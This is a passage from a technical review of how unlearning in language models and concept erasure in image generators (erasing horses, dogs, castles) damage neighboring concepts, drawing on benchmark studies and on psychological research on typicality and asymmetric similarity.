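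‖Δzⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Δzᵢ‖ − L ‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖ ‖Δθ‖

Here L limits how quickly the effect of a parameter change can vary between nearby representations. If the forgotten fact moves by 1 and L‖Δθ‖ is 2, a fact at a distance of 0.1 must move by at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.5 or more, the minimum is 0 or less, so the fact might not move at all.

The proof therefore gives a lower bound, which shows that very close facts must move but not that distant facts are safe. In their discussion, Dahal and colleagues cite an upper bound of L‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖‖Δθ‖ on how far the other fact moves. This can't be right, because a fact with the same representation as the target would then not move at all. The same argument gives a valid upper bound of ‖Δzᵢ‖ + L‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖‖Δθ‖, which gets looser with distance. In the example, the fact at distance 0.1 moves by at most 1.2 and a fact at 0.5 by at most 2. Neither bound shows that damage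 falls with distance, and a representation can move without changing the model's answer.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) measures how far the wording of the model's answers drifts from the original. In its main benchmark, RWKU, a model must forget facts about a real person, such as Stephen King, and keep related facts. Answers drifted further on retained examples that were closer to the forget set in the model's representations. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how well distance predicts the damage to a single example.

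Some of this damage may be mistaken refusals rather than lost knowledge. The paper's unlearning method rewards the model for refusing questions about the target, and refusing a nearby question by mistake would also count as drift.

The researchers measured distance from the average forget-set representation, rescaling each direction by how much the forget set varies along it. The whitened similarity in the earlier derivations instead rescales by variation in the retained data. They chose their measure because it separated forgotten examples from retained ones better than cosine or ordinary distance, but they didn't test which of the three best predicts damage. They took the representations from a model that had already learned to refuse questions about the target. That training may have moved vulnerable examples closer to the forget set, so a forecast from the untouched model might be less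 accurate.

The paper also gives some evidence that distances stay stable during unlearning, which is necessary for forecasting damage in advance. On one part of RWKU, the distances of retained examples changed by 1.1% on average during the main training, and their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). This result comes from reinforcement learning that started from the refusing model, and gradient ascent may disturb the distances much more.

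### Training models to differ in entanglement

A correlation between similarity and damage doesn't show that shared representations cause the damage, because similar topics also share vocabulary and may be similarly rare in the training data. To test the cause, researchers need to change how entangled two bodies of knowledge are inside a model while keeping the topics and unlearning methods the same. Wybitul and colleagues did this in September 2026 with six language models of 254 million parameters each.

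They trained all six on English Wikipedia and divided its articles into three groups. Biology, about 3.7% of the text, was the target. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent group, and everything else was the retained domain.

To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking. They reserved part of each layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feedforward network. While masking was on, biology articles changed only the reserved parameters. The model processed a random 10% of the other articles with the reserved part switched off, so that it learned to work without that part. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

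The six models were trained with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Longer masking moved biology further from the retained domain. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into three with higher entanglement and three with lower. The retained and adjacent domains also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues then made every model unlearn biology with three methods. The first, weighted gradient ascent, is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on retained text while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The third is RMU. None of the methods trained on the adjacent articles.

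To compare the models at the same strength of forgetting, they looked at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, equivalent to a 1.5-fold rise in perplexity. The cost is the rise in loss on the other text at that point:

| Method | Cost on retained text, most entangled model compared with least entangled models | Cost on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times higher | about 4 times higher |
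| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times higher, with overlapping error ranges | same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 times higher | no clear order |

The small effect for weight divergence regularization fits the earlier derivations, in which damage spreads through the gradients of the forgotten examples. This method never uses the forget set, so the similarity between the two domains has fewer ways to affect the result.

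RMU's results are less orderly. The model with 20% masking was still among the more entangled but did about as well as the less entangled ones. RMU also did about a hundredth as much damage on retained text as weight divergence regularization. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences between models on adjacent topics were too small to detect.

Adjacent topics matter most for predicting damage to neighbors, and only weighted gradient ascent gives a clear result for them. With that method, entanglement affected medicine and chemistry about as strongly as it affected more distant subjects. But this comparison is between models, and it doesn't show which adjacent topic was damaged most.

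The experiment rules out differences in the data and the unlearning method as explanations, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. The most obvious other change is in where the model stores its knowledge, since masking directs what it learns from biology articles into a few reserved parameters. Unlearning may do less damage because those parameters do little else, rather than because the representations are further apart. Each error range also comes from five runs that repeat only the unlearning, using one trained model per level of masking. An odd result, such as RMU's at 20%, could therefore come from a single training run.

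### Changing the forget set instead

Earlier evidence came from the opposite design, which keeps the model fixed and varies the forget set. Zhao and colleagues ranked the training pictures of image classifiers by how far their representations lay from the average of all the pictures, then formed forget sets of 3,000 pictures from different parts of the ranking. The set furthest from the average was the least entangled.

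They scored each unlearned model against a retrained reference with

(1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models on that set of pictures. Every method scored worse on the highly entangled forget set than on the less entangled one. The score doesn't isolate collateral damage, because a model that is 30 points off only on the forget set scores 0.7, and so does one that is 30 points off only on the retained pictures.

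Random labeling and SalUn did especially badly when entanglement was high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching a model the wrong label for a forgotten picture also teaches it that label for nearby retained pictures. The earlier derivation for random labels predicts the same effect.

The forget sets also differed in memorization, which is how much the model's accuracy on a picture depended on having trained on that picture. On the 10-class collection, the average memorization score was 0.08 for the least entangled set, 0.13 for the middle set and 0.39 for the most entangled. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that most methods score worse on more memorized forget sets, so memorization could explain part of the apparent effect of entanglement.

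Memorization can't easily explain the results for random labeling and SalUn. Both methods scored better on memorized pictures, so if memorization were the main cause, they should have improved on the most entangled set. Instead, they did very badly. The evidence that entanglement matters is therefore strongest for these two methods.

The entanglement score is a weaker guide. On the 100-class collection, it was four times higher for the most entangled forget set than for the least entangled one, but maximum mean discrepancy, which Zhao and colleagues used as a check, differed by less than 0.1% between the two sets. In the memorization experiment, the least memorized forget set from the 10-class collection had an entanglement score of about 21,000, thirteen times that of the "highly entangled" set. Yet most methods unlearned it with almost no difficulty. High entanglement does little harm in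 such cases because a model retrained without the pictures still recognizes them, so the original model is already close to that reference.

### Why ordinary models may hardly differ

Wybitul and colleagues found up to fourfold differences between models, while Rinberg and colleagues found almost none. These results are compatible if the models in RippleBench were about equally entangled. Rinberg and colleagues didn't measure this, but all four of their models were trained mainly on English text and tuned to follow instructions, so they may well represent biology in similar ways. Entanglement could then cause much of the damage in every model without causing any difference between them.

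Wybitul and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Under weighted gradient ascent, the three more entangled models formed one group and the three less entangled models formed another. Modest differences in entanglement within a group mattered much less than the large difference between groups. Ordinary models may differ in entanglement no more than the models within one group do.

RippleBench could also miss differences that Wybitul and colleagues would detect. It measures multiple-choice accuracy, which can stay the same while the loss rises, and it doesn't compare models at the same strength of forgetting. RMU is the only method in both studies, and Rinberg and colleagues tried it in just two models. In Wybitul and colleagues' study, RMU raised the loss on retained text so little that even a fourfold difference might not change any answers.

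Measuring entanglement in the four RippleBench models would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is correct, developers would gain little by choosing between ordinary models like these based on their entanglement. They could gain more by training a model to keep a dangerous subject separate from the start, though Wybitul and colleagues have shown this only in models much smaller than those in RippleBench.

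## Image generators: what happens to donkeys when horses are erased

Image generators allow a more direct test than language models because researchers can target a single word, such as "horse," and use a classifier to check whether the generator still draws donkeys. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which produces a vector for each word or word fragment. A second network, the denoiser, then turns noise into a picture step by step. At each step, its cross-attention layers combine the vectors with the unfinished picture, so it removes different noise for "a horse in a field" than for "a castle in a field". The denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder finally expands to full size.

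Many erasure methods choose a replacement for the target, often an empty prompt, and train the denoiser to minimize

‖n′(target) − n(replacement)‖² + ‖n′(neutral) − n(neutral)‖²

Here n is the noise the original model predicts for a prompt, and n′ is the changed model's prediction. The first term makes the model treat "horse" like the replacement, and the second preserves its output for a neutral prompt. Neither term includes donkeys, so this objective does not protect the model's ability to generate them.

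A prompt can also produce a picture of the target without naming it. After Wang and colleagues erased horses with ESD, the generator still drew a horse for about a third of the prompts that mentioned things like jockeys and racetracks without using the word "horse". Preventing this takes a broader change to the model, which makes damage to donkeys more likely.

### A lower limit on the damage

Wang and colleagues argue that this conflict is unavoidable. Their theorem gives a minimum for the preservation error:

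γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the changed generator still draws the target.
- γ is the preservation error, the average distance by which the activations for other concepts' prompts move at one chosen layer and step. Every other concept has equal weight in this average.
- κ is the activation overlap defined earlier, the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy.
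- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement in the activations.

Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174 from pairs of prompts. With that value and ε = 0.05, the minimum is about 1.5 for castle (κ = 0.27) and 4.9 for dog (κ = 0.89). No method can achieve both ε = 0 and γ = 0 if κ is above zero.

The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt that always drew a horse must now draw one with probability ε or less. The probability falls by at least 1 − ε, so the activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
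2. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the horse region. Any of their prompts that land in this overlap must move at least as far.
3. At least a share κ of the other concepts' prompts land in the overlap, so the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

The third step uses κ, which is a share of the horse region, in place of the share of the other concepts' prompts that the average in γ requires. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume in their appendix that this substitution is valid. They call the assumption mass-volume regularity and say that it holds when each concept's prompts are spread roughly evenly over its region.

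The theorem's minimum can be too high even when prompts are spread evenly over the other concepts' regions. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 10 and shares 8 of it with other concepts, so κ is 0.8. If the other concepts' regions cover a total volume of 200, only 8/200, or 4%, of their evenly spread prompts land in the overlap. The minimum is then a twentieth of what the theorem gives, and it shrinks further with each unrelated concept added to the average.

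Averaging over neighbors alone would bring the two shares closer but not make them equal. For example, a narrow concept could lie entirely inside a broad one, and so have a κ of 1, but fill only a tenth of the broad concept's region. Erasing the narrow concept would then have to move only about a tenth of the broad concept's prompts.

The second step also has a gap. A donkey prompt near the horse region produces a picture of a donkey, so erasing horses doesn't in itself require that prompt's activations to move. The proof assumes that they move because nearby activations do. Even if they move, the picture may not change, because L is only an upper bound on how quickly pictures change as activations move.

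Perfect erasure must still disturb other concepts at least a little if some of their prompts land in the overlap and move with it. Finding out whether the damage grows with κ requires experiments.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, one at a time, with 13 methods. For each target they generated about 500 pictures of candidate neighbors and 150 of unrelated controls, and a classifier labeled each picture from a list of 65 concepts. Neighbor preservation and control preservation, as defined earlier, are the shares of the original accuracy that the generator keeps. These are the averages for eight of the methods, in percent:

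| Method | Target absent when named | Neighbor preservation | Control preservation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 | 16.4 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 21.6 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 | 27.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 | 27.9 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 | 31.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 37.4 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

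STEREO's 98.5 is the average of its five separate results; the published summary has 99.8.

UCE is the least-squares method of Gandikota and colleagues, described in the section on editing. It did the least damage to neighbors but left the target in about a fifth of the pictures whose prompts named it. STEREO searches for artificial word vectors that still bring the target back, then suppresses all the directions these vectors span. It almost always removed the target, but the generator kept less than a fifth of its accuracy on neighbors.

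None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbor preservation. This is consistent with a trade-off between the two, but much of STEREO's damage to neighbors was avoidable. SLD steers each image away from the target without changing the model's parameters. It produced the target for only 0.5% of indirect prompts, compared with 3.5% for STEREO, and kept 58.8% of the accuracy on neighbors.

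### Does κ predict which targets do the most damage?

For the two methods below that erased every target thoroughly, neighbor preservation fell steadily as κ rose. ESD shows no such pattern.

| Target | κ | STEREO, neighbors | STEREO, controls | AdvUnlearn, neighbors | ESD, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 96.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 90.0 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
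| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 27.0 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

ESD's results may reflect that it erased some animals more thoroughly than others. It removed bears from 94.5% of the pictures whose prompts named them, but dogs from 75% and cats from 66%, and it preserved neighboring concepts least well when erasing bears.

With the controls included, STEREO's results look less favorable to κ. Castle has by far the lowest κ of the five, yet it has the largest difference between controls and neighbors, at 64 points. STEREO damaged unrelated concepts more when it erased animals, so part of the fall from 31.96 to 1.81 is general damage.

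The choice of neighbors also affects the scores. Dog's neighbors are all dogs themselves, while castle's are mostly other kinds of buildings. A score of 1.81 therefore partly means that STEREO removed dogs thoroughly.

Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83, to check that the trend didn't depend on castle alone, and tested four methods on them. Average neighbor preservation fell in the predicted order, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Nearly all the neighbors of these targets are subtypes, such as cobra for snake and oak for tree. The weaker trend could mean that κ predicts preservation less well when every target's neighbors are subtypes. Uneven erasure could also have hidden part of the trend, since ESD removed 98% of snakes but only 40% of trees.

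STEREO avoids that second problem because it removed at least 93% of every target. Across all ten targets, its neighbor preservation has a rank correlation of about −0.81 with κ. This correlation is the best evidence that κ can rank targets by how much an aggressive method will damage their neighbors.

Wang and colleagues also propose using κ to find targets that developers can erase cleanly. In their per-target results, the only combinations above 90% erasure and 80% neighbor preservation were castle with SEOT or AdvUnlearn, and snake with ESD. Castle and snake have the two lowest κ values. Fish, which has the next lowest, came close under ESD, with 94.5% erasure and 79.2% preservation.

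These erasures may be less thorough than they look. Even before erasure, indirect prompts produced a castle only 9.5% of the time and a snake 6.0% of the time, so the indirect test had little to detect. After ESD erased snakes, indirect prompts produced a snake 6.8% of the time.

### A test in the theorem's own units

The theorem is about how far activations move, so Wang and colleagues measured that too. Erasing castle with STEREO moved the activations for neighbor prompts by 76 units on average, while erasing one of the four animals moved them by 233 to 257. Solving the theorem for L with these distances gives nearly the same value for all five targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. They take this as a sign that STEREO operates close to the theoretical minimum.

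However, they took κ from the middle layer and the distances from a later layer, while the theorem requires both from the same layer. At the later layer, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. L is then about 0.0050 for castle and 0.0015 for cat, so the agreement disappears. The rank correlation between κ and the distances also falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

### Newer generators

In SDXL, neighbor preservation after ESD was 90.9% for cat, 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog. κ predicts this order (0.65, 0.72 and 0.92), but three targets would fall into it by chance one time in six. ESD removed dogs least thoroughly, so stronger erasure doesn't explain why their neighbors were preserved least.

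In FLUX, ESD damaged neighbors far more. Neighbor preservation was 35.6% for dog, 37.8% for cat and 40.5% for castle, while control preservation stayed above 95%. Wang and colleagues had no usable κ for FLUX.

When the target was dog, ESD removed it about equally often in all three generators (75% to 78%), but neighbor preservation was 93.5% in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77.1% in SDXL and 35.6% in FLUX. Some models may be more fragile than others, but the ESD settings and the layers changed also differed between models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setup.

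Nearly all of this evidence compares different erased concepts, not the neighbors of a single one. Wang and colleagues report how much of the horse region each neighbor covers, but not how much accuracy each neighbor lost. In their sample pictures, the model can still draw a donkey after horses are erased with ESD, but not after they are erased with STEREO. Predicting the damage to donkeys requires a separate damage score for each neighbor.

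### The effect of one erasure on each other concept

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured such scores for 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased concepts one at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25. They counted a picture as correct if the right label was among an image classifier's top five predictions, and measured the damage to a concept as the fall in its share of correct pictures.

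They chose the groups using the original generator and the classifier. For 500 pictures of English springer spaniels, for example, they counted how often other labels appeared among the classifier's top ten predictions. Clumber spaniel appeared 315 times, English setter 160, Blenheim spaniel 45 and Border collie 39. These counts rank the neighbors before anything is erased.

Erasing English springer with an empty prompt as the replacement sharply reduced accuracy on the other dogs and left most other concepts nearly unchanged. The same pattern held across the groups. This supports using classifier confusion to roughly predict which concepts are at risk, but the same kind of classifier also scored the damage, so its own confusions could make the link look stronger than it is.

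Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Part of the asymmetry may come from some erasures being stronger than others.

Bell cote (a small structure that holds a church's bells) and oboe didn't fit the pattern. They lost accuracy whatever Bui and colleagues erased, including unrelated targets such as Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The original generator drew both correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two exceptions were bell cote and projector, which that generator also drew poorly before anything was erased. A forecast based only on similarity to the target would miss these exceptions.

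Erasing several concepts together may also damage concepts that aren't close to them. In another test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten easily recognized classes at once, in four combinations. The ten include churches, parachutes, golf balls and garbage trucks, so most of the remaining classes had little in common with the targets. ESD still lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from 97.6% to 56.1%. UCE, which did the least damage in Wang and colleagues' comparison, lowered it to 49.5%. UCE erased the targets completely in this test, but not in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

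### How the replacement changes the damage

Similarity to the target is only part of the forecast, because the damage also depends on what the generator learns to draw instead. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for one target in each group:

| Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|
| A synonym | Least damage to other concepts, but the target often survived |
| Either of two related concepts | Best preservation among replacements that erased the target well |
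| The general category, such as "dog" | Related concepts still lost accuracy, and erasure was slightly weaker |
| Either of two unrelated concepts | About as much damage as an empty prompt |
| An empty prompt | Clear damage to related concepts |

Replacing the target with a related concept probably helps because it changes the neighbors' outputs less. With methods such as UCE, a layer's output for a neighbor changes by the neighbor's share of the edit multiplied by the difference between the replacement's output and the target's old output. Suppose the target's output is (10, 0) and a neighbor's share is 0.8. Replacing the target with a related concept at (8, 2) moves the neighbor's output by about 2.3, while replacing it with an unrelated one at (0, 10) moves it by about 11.3. The second change is five times as large, even though the neighbor is equally similar to the target in both cases.

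The scoring may make related replacements look somewhat better than they are. If replacing English springer with Clumber spaniel also makes English setters look more like Clumber spaniels, the classifier could still include "English setter" in its top five guesses.

Bui and colleagues built AGE, a method that searches during training for a replacement concept that the erasure would strongly disturb but whose pictures still differ from the target's. Such a concept tends to be closely related to the target. In the test with five classes erased at once, AGE kept accuracy on the remaining classes at 95.6%. The choice of replacement may not fully explain this result, because AGE also trains the model to keep drawing the replacement as before.

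### EraseBench: different kinds of related concept

Concepts can be related without looking alike. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *EraseBench*, tested four kinds of relation with more than 100 concepts and 1,000 prompts:

- objects that look similar, such as cat and tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppy, which the benchmark calls subset-superset relations
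- things that people often mention together, such as lock and key or sun and moon.

They erased one concept and measured how often a classifier recognized the related ones. The averages, in percent, were:

| Related concepts | Original | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 85.0 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Similar artists | 69.0 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
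| Same category | 92.1 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 60.1 | 36.7 |
| Common pairs | 88.5 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

MACE trains a small add-on for each target and merges it into the model, and Receler adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers. UCE again did the least damage, but it left the target recognizable in 42% of pictures in the similar-objects test, compared with 8% for Receler.

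Under most methods, objects commonly paired with the erased one lost about as much accuracy as objects similar to it. For example, erasing "lock" with ESD lowered accuracy on keys from 98% to 59%. Locks and keys don't look much alike, so a forecast based on appearance would probably miss this damage. A measure based on text might predict it, since the two words often appear together.

EraseBench doesn't test whether any similarity score predicts the size of the loss. A language model proposed most of the related concepts, and the researchers didn't measure how close these were to the erased concept inside the generator. They also left out concepts that generators consistently struggled to draw, which would exclude many concepts as fragile as bell cote and oboe. The unrelated controls for cat, goat and seal were hot air balloon and house. Both stayed at 100% under every method, but such easy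 concepts may not reveal mild damage.

The classifier can also miss damage to picture quality. Eleven people compared pictures of related concepts from the original generator with those made after a UCE erasure. They judged the original's quality better in 74% of comparisons and the erased model's better in 10%, though by the classifier's count UCE had hardly harmed similar objects. Wang and colleagues' preservation scores also depend on a classifier and could understate damage in the same way.

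*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a later version of the paper, tested more specific replacements, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh. The replacements didn't consistently improve pictures of related concepts, which fits Bui and colleagues' finding that a general category makes a poor replacement.

The later version also has separate results for individual neighbors, in percent:

| Erased | Neighbor | Original | ESD | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
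|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Lynx | 94 | 75 | 69 | 12 | 69 | 74 |
| Cat | Tiger | 100 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 86 | 99 |
| Cat | Panther | 84 | 42 | 68 | 15 | 45 | 77 |
| Goat | Sheep | 99 | 69 | 37 | 28 | 74 | 95 |
| Goat | Ibex | 46 | 31 | 40 | 45 | 33 | 14 |
| Goat | Bighorn sheep | 99 | 80 | 96 | 56 | 78 | 88 |

Tiger kept the largest share of its original accuracy under all five methods, so some neighbors of cat seem safer than others. But panther lost a larger share than lynx under ESD and MACE, and a smaller share under the other three methods.

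The results for goat vary even more. UCE cut accuracy on sheep from 99% to 37% and barely affected ibex, while AdvUnlearn cut accuracy on sheep by only 4 points and on ibex from 46% to 14%. The ibex figures are less reliable, because the classifier recognized fewer than half of the original pictures, and Amara and colleagues describe Receler as wiping out ibexes even though its score hardly changed. The sheep figures don't have this problem. Any similarity between goat and sheep measured in the original generator is the same for both methods, so it can't by itself predict both a 62-point loss and a 4-point loss.

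## What human category research predicts: typicality and graded membership

A cosine compares two concepts, such as goat and sheep. Psychologists have also studied how an item relates to its whole category, such as how good an example of a bird a penguin is. They developed their theories to explain people's judgments, not machine unlearning, but the theories suggest predictions that a single cosine can't provide, such as which member of a category would cause the most damage if unlearned, and whether unlearning "robin" damages "penguin" as much as the reverse.

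### What makes an item typical

An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. Most English speakers consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, traced such judgments to shared features. They chose 20 members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), ranging from very typical to very atypical. Twenty students had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each item.

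Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of members that had it, and added up the scores for each item. They called the total the item's family resemblance. In a toy category of four birds, it works like this:

| Bird | Attributes, with the number of birds that have each | Family resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | feathers (4), flies (3), small (2), sings (2) | 11 |
| Sparrow | feathers (4), flies (3), small (2), sings (2) | 11 |
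| Eagle | feathers (4), flies (3), hunts (1) | 8 |
| Penguin | feathers (4), swims (1) | 5 |

In the real categories, items with more family resemblance were also more typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four of the six categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. But the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two.

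Typical items also have weaker ties to other categories. When another 400 students named the categories that each item belongs to, the intended category dominated their answers more for more typical items, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.83. This suggests that removing a typical item should mostly hurt its own category, with more of the damage falling on other categories when the item is atypical. Tomato, for example, is on both the fruit list and the vegetable list, so removing it might harm members of both.

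These correlations come from categories that people already knew. For better control, Rosch and Mervis tested the explanation with invented categories of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category, and fewer with other categories, were easier to learn, quicker to identify, and rated more typical.

### Which member is the most harmful to remove

In a related study, fifteen people rated the similarity between pairs of members of a category. The researchers included the category's name as an extra item and turned the ratings into a map with similar items close together. The name and the most typical members lay nearest the center. In the five categories tested, family resemblance had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with closeness to the center.

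Central items have a high average similarity to everything else in the category. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposes a general formula for typicality in which this average is a special case:

typicality of a = average similarity of a to the members of its category

If the damage to each neighbor is proportional to its similarity to the target, the average damage across the category is proportional to the target's typicality. Unlearning robins should therefore damage other bird concepts more on average than unlearning penguins. This forecast compares targets, like the one Wang and colleagues make with κ.

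The typicality forecast can fail if damage falls steeply as similarity decreases. Suppose a robin has a similarity of 0.55 to each of four other birds, while an emperor penguin has a similarity of 0.95 to the king penguin and 0.40 to three other birds, an average of 0.54. If damage is proportional to similarity, removing the robin or the emperor penguin does almost equal harm. Under the squared-similarity rule for linear models, the average damage is 0.30 for the robin and 0.35 for the emperor penguin, because the damage to the king penguin is 0.90. Typicality should therefore work best as a forecast when damage spreads widely, and be less useful when a target has one or two near-duplicates.

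On the map, the category's name lies near the typical members, so removing robins should damage what a model knows about "bird" more than removing penguins would. The name's position also matters for image generators, where developers sometimes replace a target with its general category. If the prompt "dog" produces something close to a typical dog, replacing a typical breed with "dog" changes the output only slightly. That should spare the neighbors but may leave the target recognizable. Replacing an unusual breed with "dog" is a larger change and should do more damage. Bui and colleagues tried the general category as a replacement, but for only one target in each group, which is too few to test this.

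### Why typicality is different from degree of membership

A penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. Graded membership, the idea that an item can belong to a category to a degree, applies to other cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 students decide in each of two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions.

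Typicality ratings cannot be treated as a measure of membership, as Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed in *What some concepts might not be*. They repeated the standard rating experiments with categories that have exact definitions, such as odd numbers. People still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and confirmed faster that the better examples belonged. In another experiment, people gave graded ratings even after saying that being an odd number is not a matter of degree.

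In unlearning, category membership determines what the developer is trying to remove. Someone who removes "bird" wants penguins gone as well, however atypical they are, so the loss of penguins isn't collateral damage. There may be no fact about whether bookends are "furniture", so the developer has to decide before anyone can score the result. Once membership is settled, typicality may help predict how much each item changes.

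Membership also determines how to count the mares and puppies in Wang and colleagues' lists of neighbors. Mares are horses and puppies are dogs, so losing them is acceptable when a model unlearns the category they belong to. Donkeys are not horses, so losing them when a model unlearns horses counts as damage, even if their similarity score is high.

### One similarity scale, two kinds of judgment

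Typicality and membership may still have a common basis. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, proposes that both depend on an item's similarity to the category:

T = t(similarity), M = m(similarity)

Typicality keeps rising with similarity, whereas membership stays near 0 for dissimilar items, climbs through a borderline region and then levels off near 1. Robins and penguins are both past the borderline region, so they have equal membership even though robins are more typical. Hampton models membership with a cumulative normal curve and reports that it fits McCloskey and Glucksberg's data well, across 482 items in 17 categories. However, Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reports systematic deviations in the same data, partly because unfamiliar items get lower typicality ratings than their membership would suggest.

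The leveling-off matters for anyone measuring damage. Suppose the midpoint of the curve is at a similarity of 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.1, and that a change to the model lowers every item's similarity to its category by 0.2:

| Item | Similarity before | Accepted as a member | Similarity after | Accepted as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.90 | 100% | 0.70 | 98% |
| Penguin | 0.75 | 99% | 0.55 | 69% |
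| A borderline case | 0.50 | 50% | 0.30 | 2% |

All three items have changed by the same amount, but on a yes-or-no test of whether each one is a bird, accuracy would fall by 2 points for robins and 30 points for penguins. Scores based on right and wrong answers may therefore understate the damage to typical items. A graded score, such as the probability of the correct answer, would be less likely to miss this damage.

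### Can similarity run in one direction?

Most of the similarity measures described so far are symmetric. Tversky argued that people's judgments are not. In his contrast model, each object is a set of features, and the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A ∩ B is the set of features that objects *a* and *b* share, A − B is the set that only *a* has, and B − A is the set that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people judge how similar *a* is to *b*, they focus on *a*, so α is usually larger than β.

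Suppose the features that robins and penguins share have a prominence of 5, those that only robins have come to 5, and those that only penguins have come to 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

- S(penguin, robin) = 5 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.2
- S(robin, penguin) = 5 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

The less prominent bird is more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

Tversky tested this with 21 pairs of countries. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea." Two other groups of 77 rated similarity on a 20-point scale, and their average ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second.

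The asymmetry in Tversky's similarity ratings is hard to reproduce. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of countries and animals, including five of Tversky's own pairs. Animal pairs rated in a separate list averaged 4.88 out of 9 in both directions. Asymmetric ratings appeared only in a later experiment, in which the same people judged both directions.

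Tversky's evidence from mistakes may be more relevant, since collateral damage also consists of mistakes. He flashed pairs of letters on a screen and asked 32 people whether each letter was the same as a known standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky also says symmetry holds in many situations and is a useful approximation in many others.

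### Removing a robin and removing a penguin

The contrast model doesn't mention forgetting, so a forecast needs an extra assumption. The simplest is that removing a concept deletes all its features, including those it shares. Neighbor b then loses this share of its own features when a is removed:

f(A ∩ B) / f(B)

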